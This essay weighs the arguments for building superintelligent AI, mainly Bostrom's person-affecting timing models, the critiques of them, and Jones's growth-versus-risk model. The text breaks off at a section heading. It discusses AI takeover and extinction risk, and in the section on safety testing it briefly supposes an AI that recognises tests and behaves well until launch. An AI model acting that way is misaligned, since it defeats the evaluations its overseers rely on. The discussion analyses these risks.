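# Should Superintelligent AI Be Built? Consequentialist and Common-Good Arguments

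## What is being decided, and on what moral grounds?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and philosophers, economists, AI researchers and religious leaders disagree about whether they should. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a disaster is and how much good the technology would do. But people who agree on all the facts can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whose welfare counts, or about whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Consequentialists judge a choice by its outcomes alone, while other writers start from the common good of a community. People have used each approach to argue both for and against building superintelligence.

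Writers define superintelligence differently. The definition above is close to the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, uses a less demanding definition. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) counts any AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that such a system could also act in the physical world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lesser milestone, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least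 as well as the most competent humans.

The other term to define is launch, which means the wide deployment of a superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats launch as a single event. He grants that it may actually be a long series of small advances and deployments, but he thinks the structure of the choice is easier to see in the simple case.

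### How close the choice is

The leading public AI models are rapidly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and their abilities are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR charts the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. On the original chart that length doubled every four months, and the update finds some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. They designed tests for AI, for example, and METR staff found none of them useful. The companies are open about their goal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo,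 Alexander and colleagues, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote of aiming at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of progress at that company at about twice its historical rate. (Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.) In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other forecasts, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's of superintelligence by 2030 and the alignment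 researcher Paul Christiano's of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and notes that there are many sceptics. One of them, Ramez Naam, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times those that Google sees. Rendall and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Most people now living can expect to be alive then.

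### The options

The simplest course is to build superintelligence as fast as possible. The political case for this rests mostly on rivalry between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues collect these statements to argue against them, saying that a country that races may lose, may provoke a war, or may win but with nobody in control of the result. There is also a humanitarian case for speed. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths.

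A second course is to build quickly and then pause before launch, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He argues that safety researchers now have to work on precursors of the system that will matter, but once it exists they can study it directly, run it under constraints and perhaps use it to help with the work. A month of caution would then improve safety more than a month does today. Those gains would shrink as researchers solved the easier problems, so he usually recommends a pause of months or a few years.

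Slowing development along the way is a different proposal, though people often call it a pause too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that building too fast is reckless, but that not building would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. His company, Anthropic, has since delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the decision in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) says he thinks this is far too little. He expects that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so he favours pausing research as soon as possible and then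 negotiating an international deal.

Others would permit building only once set conditions are met. In October 2025 (the date given in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), scientists and public figures signed a statement asking for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Hardin records that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, called this only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. OpenAI, which hopes to build superintelligence, has also accepted conditions, at least in words. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman ask for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and say they would rather never build it than give up human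 control. The statement would stop work on superintelligence until its builders have made their case, but OpenAI intends to keep building smarter AI in the meantime.

The last option is never to build it, which few people defend outright. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Some signatories of the 2025 statement gave reasons that go further than its text. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both called superintelligence completely unnecessary, since controllable tools could deliver the benefits. The actor Stephen Fry said that it would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, the first condition can never be met, so a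 conditional prohibition would be permanent.

### Ways of counting

To compare these options, a consequentialist needs a way to handle uncertain outcomes. The standard tool is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A treatment with a 50% chance of saving ten people has an expected value of five lives saved, the same as one that saves five people for certain.

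Calculating expected value requires a theory of what is valuable, and total utilitarianism is a demanding one. On this view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, no matter who enjoys it or when. A happy life in the year 5000 counts as much as an equally happy life today. The view also implies that creating more happy people makes the world better, other things being equal.

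Many people reject that last part. They hold a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, which in this debate means those already alive. On this view, someone whose existence depends on our choice has no claim on us to be created. On the impersonal view, which includes total utilitarianism, the welfare of possible future people counts even if they exist only because of our choice. Bostrom bases his models only on the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later, so his results don't settle what a total utilitarian should do.

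The distinction matters for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nielsen separates this from catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people but leave survivors. If only the living count, a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would be nearly as bad as one that killed everyone. On the impersonal view, extinction could be far worse, because survivors might rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

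Discounting reduces the weight of a benefit by a set percentage for each year it is delayed. Some reasons to discount are practical, such as the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. Bostrom counts that chance separately, so his discount rate reflects only pure time preference, which means caring less about something just because it comes later. At 3% a year, his middle rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today.

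The common good is the shared conditions and relationships that let all members of a community flourish. Those who appeal to it hold that it is more than the sum of private benefits. Peace and self-government are typical examples, since nobody can own a private share of either. Deciding whether anyone may trade them for extra years of life requires a theory of the common good.

### One gamble, counted twice

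Suppose that eight billion people are alive and each has 40 years left. That makes 320 billion life years if nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose that building it carries a 10% risk of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives each person 60 years. The expected total is then

0.9 × 60 × 8 billion = 432 billion life years.

If only people alive today count, building superintelligent AI comes out ahead by 112 billion life years. The assumptions behind this figure do not favour AI. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, which he gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. He assumes they would have 60 years left with it, in a case where medicine never addresses the underlying processes of ageing. Building comes out ahead whenever (1 − *p*) × 60 is greater than 40, where *p* is the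 risk that the AI kills everyone, so the living should accept any risk below one in three.

Now suppose, as an illustration, that 10^16 people will live in the future if humanity survives, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. The same 10% risk then means an expected loss of 10^15 lives.

| | Do not build | Build, at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Life years of those alive now | 320 billion | 432 billion |
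| Expected future lives | 10^16 | 9 × 10^15 |

If future people are counted and each lives 70 years, the expected loss from building superintelligent AI is more than 600,000 times the gain to the living. The acceptable risk drops from one in three to roughly one in four million. The two rows of the table differ only in whose lives are included, not in any assumption about the technology.

Discounting matters even if only people alive now are counted. At 3% a year, 40 years of life are worth about 23 undiscounted years and 60 years are worth about 28. Building is still better at a 10% risk, since 90% of 28 is about 25, but the highest risk worth taking falls from a third to about a sixth because the extra years come last and are discounted most.

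Both verdicts depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. The impersonal verdict assumes that the future would be equally good with or without superintelligence, since the same 10^16 lives follow survival in both columns. If superintelligence would make the surviving future more than a ninth better or larger, that gain would outweigh a 10% risk of losing the future, because 0.9 × 10/9 = 1. Enthusiasts expect a far larger gain. But people might also survive a launch and lose their freedom or their say over what happens next, which are both among the concerns Hardin lists. In that case, building would be worse than the table suggests.

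The table also includes no risk of extinction for a world without superintelligence. Bostrom objects to any such baseline and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have risky surgery. If humanity faced a 15% chance of extinction without superintelligence, and a successful launch would remove that risk, then building it at a 10% risk would be safer for future people too. Nielsen gives a reason to doubt that a launch would remove the risk. He worries that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of what he calls recipes for ruin, cheap technologies capable of ending humanity. He worries this could happen even if particular systems refused dangerous requests, because other people would build systems that didn't.

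The 10% risk can't be calculated from past launches, because there haven't been any. In one of his models, Bostrom treats the risk as unknown when the systems first become available and gives equal weight to seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. At that average, building is worse even for people now alive, with 240 billion expected life years against 320 billion if it isn't built. Bostrom chose the seven values to explore a model, not to forecast the risk, but they show that the person-affecting verdict depends on a number that informed people estimate very differently. The impersonal verdict is much less sensitive to that number. If the rest of the set-up is accepted, building looks worthwhile only when the risk is below one in four million.

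Finally, both calculations add up benefits and losses across people. The 40 years in the example are an average. If a successful launch left everyone with 60 more years regardless of age, a child's expected remaining years would fall from 75 to 54, while an 80-year-old's would rise from nine to 54. The total would increase even though the child would be worse off. The total also doesn't depend on whether anybody agreed to the gamble. In a national poll that Hardin cites, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. A consequentialist can count public anger as one more harm. The signatories who ask for strong public buy-in have made it a condition, which a surplus of 112 billion life years would not satisfy.

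## Is a large risk worth taking for the people alive today?

The most detailed argument for taking the risk is Bostrom's February 2026 working paper on timing. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and he starts from the fact that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, and that almost everyone alive now will die within a few decades. He responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

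Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient with advanced coronary disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which opponents sometimes use and in which a healthy person risks a life that was in no danger. Without an operation, the heart patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how long and how good those years would be, how much the patient minds risk, how much distant years matter, and whether a better surgeon is likely to come along, and Bostrom puts a number on each of these.

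### Now or never

His simplest model has two options, launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If the risk of death is the same every year, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400 years. (Half of people would die within about 970 years, and a few would live far longer than 1,400.)

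Let *x* be the probability that launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The earlier example, in which a successful launch gave people 60 years, had a limit of one in three. The only change is the number of years that success would bring.

Bostrom's general rule also allows for life getting better as well as longer. Launching immediately is worthwhile if

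x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, which is 1/40, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q₀ without superintelligence and q₁ after a successful launch. Multiplying years by their quality gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, a standard unit in health economics. Someone who never sees a launch can expect q₀/m₀ QALYs. Someone who faces a launch now can expect q₁/m₁ with probability 1 − x and nothing otherwise, which averages to (1 − x)q₁/m₁. The rule is the condition for this average to be larger than q₀/m₀.

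The limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6% if life after launch is twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. Quality matters much more when success brings only 60 years. The limit then rises from 33% to 67% if life is twice as good, and to 93% if it is ten times as good.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone the operation. If safety research keeps lowering the risk, waiting is worth something, but people die in the meantime. To find the best delay, Bostrom supposes that a launch today would carry a risk p₀ and that research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. A launch after *t* years then carries a risk of

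p₀ × e^(−rt),

where *r* is the rate of decline. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

The expected number of life years for someone alive today, if launch comes at time *t*, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part counts the years before launch. In the second part, e^(−m₀t) is the chance of living long enough to see the launch, 1 − p₀e^(−rt) is the chance that it goes well, and 1/m₁ is the 1,400 years that follow. At the best moment to launch, waiting slightly longer would neither add to this total nor reduce it. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero and cancelling the common factors gives

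p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

and solving for *t* gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

In the equation before last, the left side is the risk at the moment of launch, and the right side doesn't contain p₀. So the advice is to wait until the risk has fallen to a certain level and then launch, and that level is the same however dangerous the technology was to begin with. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the level is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%.

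If the risk is 50% today, the best time to launch in the model is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. A person alive today could then expect about 910 years of life, against 700 with an immediate launch. Although 21% of people die during the wait, a person's chance of being alive after a successful launch rises from 50% to 64%. Waiting 30 years would reduce the risk to only 2%, but fewer than half of the people alive today would be left to benefit, and life expectancy would be about 670 years, lower than with an immediate launch.

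Suppose the risk is 5% today. That is already below 19%, so the best choice is to launch at once. Another year of research would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, while everyone would face a 2.5% chance of dying from something else in the meantime. If the risk is 50%, the first year of research lowers it by five percentage points, so waiting is better.

As safety progress slows, the best delay first lengthens and then drops to zero. For an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom finds a best delay of about a year if the risk falls by 99% a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50%, and 9.4 years if it falls by 10%. If it falls by 1% or less, the best delay is zero, because people would die faster than the technology got safer. The best delay reaches decades only when the initial risk is extreme. For a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, it is 35.5 years. (For a 95% risk falling at the same rate,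 his table gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.) With no safety progress, even a 95% risk is worth taking immediately, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life gives an expected 70 years, compared with 40 without superintelligence.

All these delays are too short because the model assumes that people die at a steady rate of 2.5% a year. In a population of eight billion, that would be 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so a delay of a few years leads to fewer deaths than the model implies. Using the present death rate of about 0.8% for m₀ would lengthen the wait in the 50% example to nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. That wait is too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The right answer for this example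 is somewhere between the results for the two rates.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The table uses the example of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The delays are Bostrom's, and the other two columns follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
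|---|---|---|---|
| None (life years only) | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Risk aversion, γ = 0.26 | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting changes the delay modestly but greatly lowers the now-or-never limit. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary expected 40 years is worth about 18. (The earlier figure of 23 years was for a fixed span of 40, whereas here some people die early and others late.) Success multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by 35 without discounting, but by less than two with it. Someone who values later years less simply because they are later therefore has much less reason to gamble on gaining more of them.

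A better quality of life after launch favors launching sooner, since every year of waiting is a year of the worse kind of life. But in the example with discounting, no improvement in quality, however large, would justify launching while the risk was above 34%, because waiting would still do more to raise a person's chance of reaching the better life. A large gain in quality can also reverse the effect of discounting. Impatience gives a person less reason to hurry if the main benefit is centuries of extra life, since most of it is far away, but more reason if the main benefit is a much better life starting on launch day.

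The last row deals with risk aversion. So far, 1,400 years have counted as exactly 35 times as good as 40, but most people would probably value ten extra years more if they had 30 left than if they had 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which *x* discounted QALYs have a value of

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

The risk-aversion coefficient, γ, sets how quickly extra years of life lose value. At zero, they lose none. Bostrom's middle value is 0.26, which he takes from studies of how people value length of life.

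The value γ = 0.26 can be illustrated with a coin flip in which heads multiplies your remaining life and tails kills you at once. Someone with γ = 0 would accept if heads more than doubled their remaining life, while someone with γ = 0.26 would require a little over two and a half times as much. Bostrom says that few people would accept a doubling, even with a small bonus. Many would presumably also refuse a tripling, and for them 0.26 is too low. At γ = 1 or above, the formula would give a very different answer, since it would treat immediate death as infinitely bad and no risk of it would be worth taking today. Bostrom's conclusion that risk aversion does not change the overall picture holds for the mild aversion he tests, with γ up to 0.35.

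### A pause at the right moment

The advice to build quickly and pause before launch depends on a further change to the model. The risk now falls fastest just after a launchable system first exists, rather than at a steady rate. In Bostrom's scenarios, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first weeks or months, then 25% for around a year, then 5% or 10% for several years, and 2% after that.

The simplest timing model shows why this leads to short pauses. While the risk is falling by 70% a year, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above about 2%. Once it is falling by only 2% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 54%. So for most starting risks, the best plan is to wait through the rapid progress and launch when it slows.

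When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose the speed of development, the best launch date in many scenarios is earlier than the default, because reaching the period of rapid progress sooner is beneficial. Speeding up is good advice only if whoever gets there first then pauses. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, and that a company can pause on its own only until a competitor catches up. A company that hurried because it planned to pause, but then couldn't, would have given up years of safety research without any benefit in return.

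He also considers the possibility that the world becomes more dangerous during the pause before the finished system is launched. Slightly less advanced AI might spread the ability to make bioweapons, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a war. If these dangers doubled the death rate, the best pause would be somewhat shorter.

So far, the decision-maker has known how risky the system is. Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who is unsure of the risk and learns about it from safety tests. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of the seven values between 1% and 99%, and the system is tested each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that point. By the first test, the seven possible values average 40%. A pass lowers that average to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

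Because test results arrive over time, it makes no sense to fix a launch date in advance. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios the expected delay is still short, and if the system was fairly safe to begin with, launch typically comes within a year or two. The tests can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom also assumes that a riskier system always fails more often. If a system recognised a test and behaved well until launch, passing would no longer be evidence of safety, but the decision-maker would still grow more confident with every pass.

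### The old, the young and the worst off

These delays are averages, and the best delay varies from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date under the formula is today for an 80-year-old expected to live nine more years, and about 15 years from now for a child expected to live 75 more. Bostrom points out that the sick, the poor and the miserable also tend to gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it fails.

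Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It gives extra weight to the people who would gain from an early launch, because they tend to be worse off, and so the best delay is shorter. The old and the sick have a further claim because they can't wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that poor people have fewer years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations, because the gap in life expectancy outweighs the difference in age.

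The answer then depends on what makes someone badly off. Measuring it by years left gives the old priority and favours an earlier launch, while measuring it by years lived so far gives the young priority. Bostrom rejects the second measure. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He finds total length of life a more plausible measure. In rich countries it also favours a shorter delay, since children can expect decades of medical progress and will probably live longer lives than people who are old now. In poor countries, where many newborns die, he thinks the answer is unclear.

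Only the measure he calls the "full cup" clearly lengthens the delay. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond 70 does a person little good, as if life were a cup that can only hold so much. If so, most of the 1,400 years are worth little. The old have had their share and gain little from a launch, while the young could lose decades they would otherwise almost certainly have had. A prioritarian who accepts this view would give the young more weight and wait until the risk was low.

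Bostrom thinks that this view confuses old age with the problems that usually come with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If medicine restored people to youthful health and their friends lived on too, he sees no reason why a year should be worth less because 70 others came before it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that life keeps its value after 80, but it is little evidence of how valuable life would be after 800 years.

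The prioritarian argument faces a separate objection. Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. But if a launch kills everyone, the many children who die at three or four will be among the worst-off people in history. A prioritarian who ranks people by how their lives actually turn out would give those deaths extra weight, which is a reason to wait longer.

### Would a successful launch end ageing?

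The high limits on acceptable risk depend on a successful launch ending ageing, and nobody has shown that it would. The 1,400-year figure comes from an assumption about death rates, not a biological finding. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and describes it as theoretical. Bostrom calls his figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. His overall conclusion, that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, "becomes clear" in one version of the paper but only "becomes plausible" in another.

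How much doubt about the biology matters depends on whether future years are discounted. Suppose that a successful launch has only a 10% chance of ending ageing, and otherwise leaves lifespans and the quality of life as they are. Without discounting, a successful launch still gives 176 expected years of life, and any now-or-never risk below 77% is worth taking. At a 3% discount rate, the limit drops to 7%. Discounting makes the gain small even if the medicine works, so only someone who values all years equally can be very sceptical about the biology and still accept the argument.

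Bostrom's model also has everyone's death rate fall on the day of launch. Yet he says many medical breakthroughs from less advanced AI would need long clinical trials, and then more time to reach most of the world. Superintelligence might shorten this, but if the treatments took 20 years to arrive, 39% of people would die before then at the model's death rate. He leaves aside whether some countries would benefit more than others. If only the rich got the treatment, the average benefit could be enormous while most people gained nothing, and the prioritarian argument for speed would be much weaker.

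Medicine might also learn to treat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom grants that this would change his answer considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, delaying launch by 50 years could make sense, because their risk of dying over those 50 years would be about the same as it is over less than ten years today. Critics object that he models the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough, though it would make more difference than almost anything else in the paper. Bostrom has replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, that AI might speed it up, and that this is one more reason for any pause to come late. He still gives no estimate, so the best delay for people alive today could be much longer than his main results suggest.

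The models leave out bad outcomes other than death, such as the loss of freedom mentioned earlier. Some people would consider permanent subjection to a small group worse than dying. Bostrom mentions survival after a failed launch only as a reason to accept more risk. He argues that because a misaligned superintelligence (one that doesn't pursue the goals its makers intended) might not kill everyone, the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. That follows only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

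### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills, instead of the chance that it kills everybody. Critics have based an objection on this. Suppose that killing 97% of people would give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion life years, more than the 320 billion that eight billion people with 40 years each would have. In the now-or-never model, the massacre is therefore the better choice, for the same reason that a 97% risk of extinction is, yet almost everyone would find the massacre monstrous.

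Bostrom has replied that the model was meant to show that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. He built other models because this one ignores how the years are distributed and whether extra years lose value. Those models lower the limit less than one might expect. Without discounting, γ = 0.26 lowers it only from 97% to 93%. The critics add that the later models still allow risks whose expected death toll would be horrifying if it were certain. In the 50% example, about 6.3 billion of the people now alive would still be living at launch, and a 19% death toll among them would be 1.2 billion people.

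He has also replied that killing people is different from allowing technology to progress, and that a massacre would give some people centuries of life and others nothing, whereas in his gamble everyone shares the same fate. The inequality is a real difference between the two cases. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because launching a superintelligence is also something that people do, and in these models they know the risk when they do it.

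The critics also argue that anyone who gives even slight weight to future people has a reason to think the gamble worse than the massacre, because survivors of the massacre could rebuild. People who reject the massacre because of its death toll would then have to reject the gamble too, unless they give inequality, or the difference between killing and risking death, more weight than the survival of humanity.

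### Children, humanity and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. He says Bostrom has greatly influenced his thinking about AI, but he finds the paper's enthusiasm for speed "abhorrent." One of his complaints is that the paper is mostly about people's well-being and hardly about what they want. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was mad. This is his guess, not a survey result, but the paper does give too little attention to what people want. A person might reasonably want their children to outlive them, or want humanity to continue, more than they want an extra thousand years.

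Bostrom does discuss people's concern for each other. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of living relatives, but it doesn't cover the wish for grandchildren who haven't been born yet, or the wish that the world not end. Bostrom has said that the second wish belongs in an impersonal analysis, which he hasn't done. Yet living people have that wish, so a person-affecting view that respected their wishes would have to include it.

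Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. He wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom, answering a similar criticism, has said that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that one can study the costs and benefits without settling who should decide. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but not of the surgery analogy. Unlike a heart patient offered an operation, people can't refuse a superintelligence that someone else launches, even if their age and health make waiting the better choice for them.

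In the paper, Bostrom explicitly sets aside the impersonal view and makes no policy recommendation. He opens one version by saying that the impersonal analysis "might never get done," and that anyone who wants to know the best date all things considered would need to take other factors into account. He adds that nobody controls the launch date, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Häggström calls the restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause," since it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it. Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers routinely work out what a theory implies without accepting it. He has also admitted that people may well quote the paper without its qualifications, which is easy to do with his summary, "swift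 to harbor, slow to berth," because it sounds like advice.

Bostrom's better argument for taking the person-affecting view seriously is that governments act much more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on services for people alive now. His critics accept this but point out that one can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction. They add that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, each would have had grounds to risk extinction for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might not have lasted until now.

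Even a limited concern for later generations makes a large difference in the models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they would wait nearly 20 years before launch instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

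## How much risk of extinction could economic growth justify?

Bostrom values superintelligence mainly for the years of life it might add. Economists have asked how much danger would be worth accepting for higher incomes, and have treated longer life as a separate benefit. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gave a detailed answer in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024. He uses risk figures he calls "completely made up" because his aim is to find out which assumptions matter. The speed of growth often matters less than how much people who are already well off would gain from becoming richer still.

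### When to stop

In Jones's simple model, society chooses the number of years, *T*, to run advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a probability δ that AI kills everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society then switches the AI off, and the survivors' consumption stays at its new level for ever. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive as soon as society chooses *T*.

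Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, on a scale where death is zero. With *N* people and a discount rate of ρ, expected well-being is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running AI slightly longer makes everyone richer but adds to the chance that they lose everything. At the best stopping point these effects balance, so that

g × u′(c) × c = δ × u(c),

where u′(c) is the well-being from one extra unit of consumption. Rearranging gives Jones's rule, which is to stop when

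v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate of the value of a life is about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, at a yearly extinction risk of 1%. Then g/δ is 10. Since a year of life is worth only six years of consumption today (v(c) = 6), society should start running the AI. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and they should stop when it reaches ten. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is less than six, so society should not run the AI. With 10% growth, AI is worth running only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%, a sixth of the growth rate.

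How long to run it depends on how quickly v(c) rises, and so on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ. Bostrom applied γ to extra years of life, with a middle value of 0.26. Jones applies it to extra consumption, where economists usually choose 1 or more. His formula for well-being is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

or ū + ln(c) when γ = 1. The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones sets it so that v(c) equals six at today's American consumption, whatever the value of γ. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, he gets these results:

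| γ | Best running time | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The first row follows from v(c) = 6 + ln(c), with today's consumption set at 1. v(c) reaches ten when ln(c) reaches four, which requires a 55-fold rise in consumption. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving that long at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57%.

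### Why infinite wealth adds so little

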